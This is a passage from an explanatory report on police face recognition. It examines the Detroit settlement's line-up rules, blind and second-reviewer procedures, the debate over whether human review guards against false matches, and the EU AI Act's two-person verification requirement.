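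Police have made wrongful arrests despite such rules. The Florence and Jacksonville Beach departments had them when their detectives pursued Osorio and Dillon. Detroit's police commissioners approved one in 2019, according to the news site BridgeDetroit, and officers arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. But the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* maintains that Detroit had no face recognition policy when police ran the search in Robert Williams's case, although the state police sent a warning with the result.

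In Woodruff's case, the police may have obeyed the lead-only rule, because the officer had the victim's choice from a line-up as well as the match. But an officer can follow that rule without knowing that a witness is likely to choose a lookalike.

A detective can follow the rule without questioning what he already believes. If he is sure that Cole is the thief, he can comply by finding one more piece of evidence against him. Kentucky's wording may encourage this, because it requires the investigator to establish that the person found is the culprit, not whether he is. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2025), another template for police departments, is better in this respect because it requires a search of police databases for reasons to think the match is right or wrong, such as a record that the person was in custody at the time. But it also lists eyewitness identification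 as a way to corroborate a match, and in more than half of the ACLU's fifteen cases a witness had picked the wrong person.

A detective also can't tell from the word "lead" how likely the match is to be right. In the hypothetical searches of a million people, that probability ranged from 1 to 82 percent, and the same warning could have come with any of those results.

White and colleagues told the UK Parliament that false matches can do significant harm even when police use them only as leads. They were especially worried about galleries of plausible suspects, such as people with convictions or people who live near the crime. If police search only local people with convictions for theft, every innocent person the search could return lives nearby and has a record. Neither fact therefore makes the match more likely to be right, but both would look like corroboration in the case file.

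Telling people to be careful may not help much. Students told to ignore the labels on pairs of faces still did worse when the labels were wrong than when they were right. Ben Green (2022) cites research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The lead-only rule is still worth having because it gives a supervisor or a judge a clear reason to refuse an arrest, but there is much less reason to think that it keeps a detective's mind open.

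### Detroit's limits on line-ups

Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit in June 2024 produced much more specific rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Several deal with line-ups that follow a face search. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls such a line-up "rigged", because it includes someone a computer picked for his resemblance to the culprit.

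The rules are part of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Before any photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. Officers may not arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up, and an arrest that follows a match needs written approval from two commanding officers. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the security contractor who picked Williams after watching the footage.

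The officer who presents the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect, and must show them one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness about the face search, and the line-up must not include the photograph the search returned.

Only the requirement for prior evidence does much to address the suspect's resemblance to the culprit, because it makes police less likely to show a witness a lookalike. The suspect looks like the culprit whoever presents his photograph and whichever photograph of him they use. The ACLU expects witnesses who see one photograph at a time to be less likely to settle for the closest face. But the students in Argueta and colleagues' experiment saw the photographs one at a time, and they still chose the innocent man drawn from the largest gallery in 20 percent of line-ups.

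Other rules give detectives and judges information they have often lacked. The lead report must include the probe image before and after any editing, anything about the image that makes the result less reliable, and the number of other pictures of the matched person in the database. If the database holds four more pictures of Cole and the search returned none of them, the detective has a reason to doubt the match. The report also includes a warning that any result will be false if the culprit has no photograph in the database. Officers must attach the report to a warrant request, so a judge would learn about the search, unlike the judges who signed the warrants for Osorio and Tolbert.

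One weakness of the form is that its section on further investigation has boxes for evidence such as a DNA match, a fingerprint hit, telephone records and witness statements, but none for an alibi or a check that found nothing. An officer could write these under "Other", but the form doesn't prompt them to.

### What has happened in Detroit since

The police now search far less often. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025). The others come from BridgeDetroit, which reports 28 searches for 2024 rather than the department's 27.

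| Year | Searches | Searches with a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The department attributes the fall in searches to policy changes it made in August 2024 under the settlement, but those changes can't explain all of it. Even if all 27 searches in 2024 took place in the first half of the year, before the settlement, police were searching at only about half the 2023 rate. Fortune (2024) reports that the police chief had already announced new policies in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public.

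Fewer searches mean fewer false matches for investigators to believe, but the drop doesn't show that detectives who receive a match now judge it more independently. With only one lead in 2025, researchers have almost nothing to study. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no searches that broke policy in 2025, up to 21 December. This is the department's own count, and it covers searches, not line-ups or arrests.

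An audit required by the settlement could reveal more. The department had to review arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and record whether independent evidence supported each one. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but couldn't immediately supply a summary. It also said it has no data on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction.

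Without such data, nobody can tell how much the rules have hindered investigations. The 40 possible matches of 2023 probably included some real culprits, whom detectives would now have to find another way, if they found them at all. Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, wrote that no one anywhere had yet measured the benefits of police face recognition against its risks.

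### Judging the faces before seeing the machine's answer

Detroit's line-up rules apply after a reviewer has accepted a match. An agency can also protect the reviewer's own comparison by controlling what he sees and when, an approach that forensic scientists often call sequential unmasking. In Cole's case, it could work like this:

1. The reviewer sees only the original frame. He writes down what he can make out, including an ear lobe that hangs free, and decides whether the picture is good enough to compare.
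2. A colleague runs the search, removes the names, ranks, scores and criminal records from the fifty candidates, and shuffles them.
3. The reviewer compares every candidate with the frame and records his answers. He rejects Cole, whose ear lobes are attached.
4. He then sees the ranks and scores. He may change an answer, but the original stays on file.
5. Another reviewer repeats the comparison without knowing what he decided.

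Writing the features down first guards against the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. If Cole's reviewer later decides that the free ear lobe was only a shadow, an auditor can see that the reviewer changed his mind after looking at Cole. The Mayfield error is a good reason to take this step, but it doesn't show how much the step helps.

Green cites studies in which people made better decisions with an algorithm's help when they answered before seeing its suggestion, though the decisions were not about faces. But in the time-pressure experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, a wrong verdict from the machine still made many people abandon a correct first answer. Answering first still preserves an answer that the machine had not influenced, which is useful to the detective if the agency passes on both that answer and the final one.

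The passport staff's results with shuffled lists showed that hiding ranks and scores won't make a poor reviewer accurate. Dror and Wertheim's experiments with shuffled fingerprint lists came closest to a direct trial of this safeguard, but their results were inconclusive.

Hiding the scores also removes information that the London trials suggest can be useful. An agency can keep most of this information by withholding the scores until the reviewer has answered and then combining the two judgements. Phillips and colleagues found that a similar combination improved accuracy on average. They did not test people who had seen the scores first, so their experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from keeping the judgements separate.

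The procedure also takes time. With a ranked list, a reviewer can stop at the first convincing face, but with a shuffled list he has to look at all fifty. If the extra work took an hour per search, Detroit's 102 searches in 2023 would have required about two and a half weeks of one person's time, and the Ohio county that ran 975 searches in nearly six months would have needed one more full-time employee. That is little time compared with the months that Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson spent in custody. But a small department may have only one person trained to compare faces, and with live recognition, officers have a few seconds before the person walks away.

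### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

Detroit's rules and both Kentucky templates require a second reviewer, but none requires hiding the first reviewer's answer. In Detroit, the examiner must "corroborate" a lead with a colleague. Kentucky's model policy calls for an "independent analysis" but doesn't define "independent". Under the League of Cities' policy, the second examiner receives the pictures only if the first believes they match, so receiving them reveals the first examiner's answer. To hide it, an agency would have to send the second reviewer some pairs that the first had rejected, or decoys like those the FBI planned after the Mayfield case.

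It makes sense to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, since another person's opinion swayed volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study as much as a computer's did. A blind second review removes the colleague's influence, but a close resemblance can still sway the second reviewer.

A second blind review still helps when the same lookalikes tend to fool both reviewers, but it catches fewer errors than it would if their errors were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer accepts 20 of 100 false matches. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, all 20 get through. If both judge blind and their errors are unrelated, only 4 do. But suppose 20 of the 100 are very close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 80 percent of these and 5 percent of the rest. Each reviewer still accepts 20 false matches (16 + 4), and both accept 13 of them (12.8 + 0.2). The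 second blind review then catches 7 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, rather than 16.

Requiring two reviewers to agree also loses true matches. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, volunteers accepted about two-thirds of the true matches. If two such reviewers judged independently, both would accept only about 44 percent. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people tend to find the same pairs easy. An agency could reduce the loss by reporting disagreements. A detective who hears that one reviewer accepted Cole and another rejected him still has a lead and a better idea of how weak it is.

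### Whether human review excuses bad software

Green doubts that human review can do what policymakers expect of it. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents about government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check it.

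Green also argues that such policies do harm because the promise of human review reassures the public that even a flawed system is safe. Officials then face less pressure to show that the system works, and when it fails, they can blame the person who used it. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that face recognition had not failed. According to Green, the chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the software vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to introduce the system.

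He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human review works, and that the public then be able to review and reject it. He favours a ban on police face recognition.

White and colleagues, who study how people compare faces, call human review "a critical safeguard". They advised Parliament that agencies can substantially reduce errors by selecting reviewers for natural ability and training them properly. They also want each agency to test the software and the reviewers together, on pictures from its own casework. They warn that this costs far more than buying and installing the software.

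White and colleagues describe human review as necessary but not sufficient, and neither side would defend a rule that only requires a person to look at the match. The two sides disagree about whether better reviewers would be good enough to justify keeping the system.

White and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to that question, because many of the studies Green cites are about predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't check a prediction like that when making the decision, whereas a reviewer can compare two faces and may find a mole that rules a man out. Green also cites the London trials, where he says police judged matches correct three times as often as they were. But those officers also rejected some false matches, so their review, though poor, was better than none.

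Selecting able reviewers improves accuracy but does not necessarily make their judgements independent. The fingerprint experts who reversed their judgements after hearing a misleading story averaged 17 years' experience. Even an agency with excellent reviewers therefore has a reason to hide the scores and criminal records from them.

Green's argument about blame is better supported. In Dillon's case, the sheriff's office that runs FACES blamed the officer. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is also close to the testing that White and colleagues recommend. Few police forces could meet that demand now if, like Detroit's, they don't know how many arrests have followed a match.

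### The EU's two-person check

European Union law forbids any action based on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance.

Requiring two people to confirm an identification is meant to prevent action when one reviewer accepts a false match, because the other's doubt is enough to stop it. At the last London trial, by contrast, street officers sometimes stopped people whose matches the control room had rejected.

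The word "separately" suggests two independent judgements, but the article doesn't forbid the second person from knowing the first's answer. An explanatory passage of the law, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to be from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. Two officers at the same screen might therefore comply, although a court could interpret "separately" more strictly.

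*Article 14* also waives the check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception can therefore apply to agencies whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The check is not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the start date of the rules for high-risk systems, including biometric ones, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Before the new date, governments could require each of the two people to record an answer before learning the other's. This blind check would take little extra work and would let researchers count how often the two disagree.
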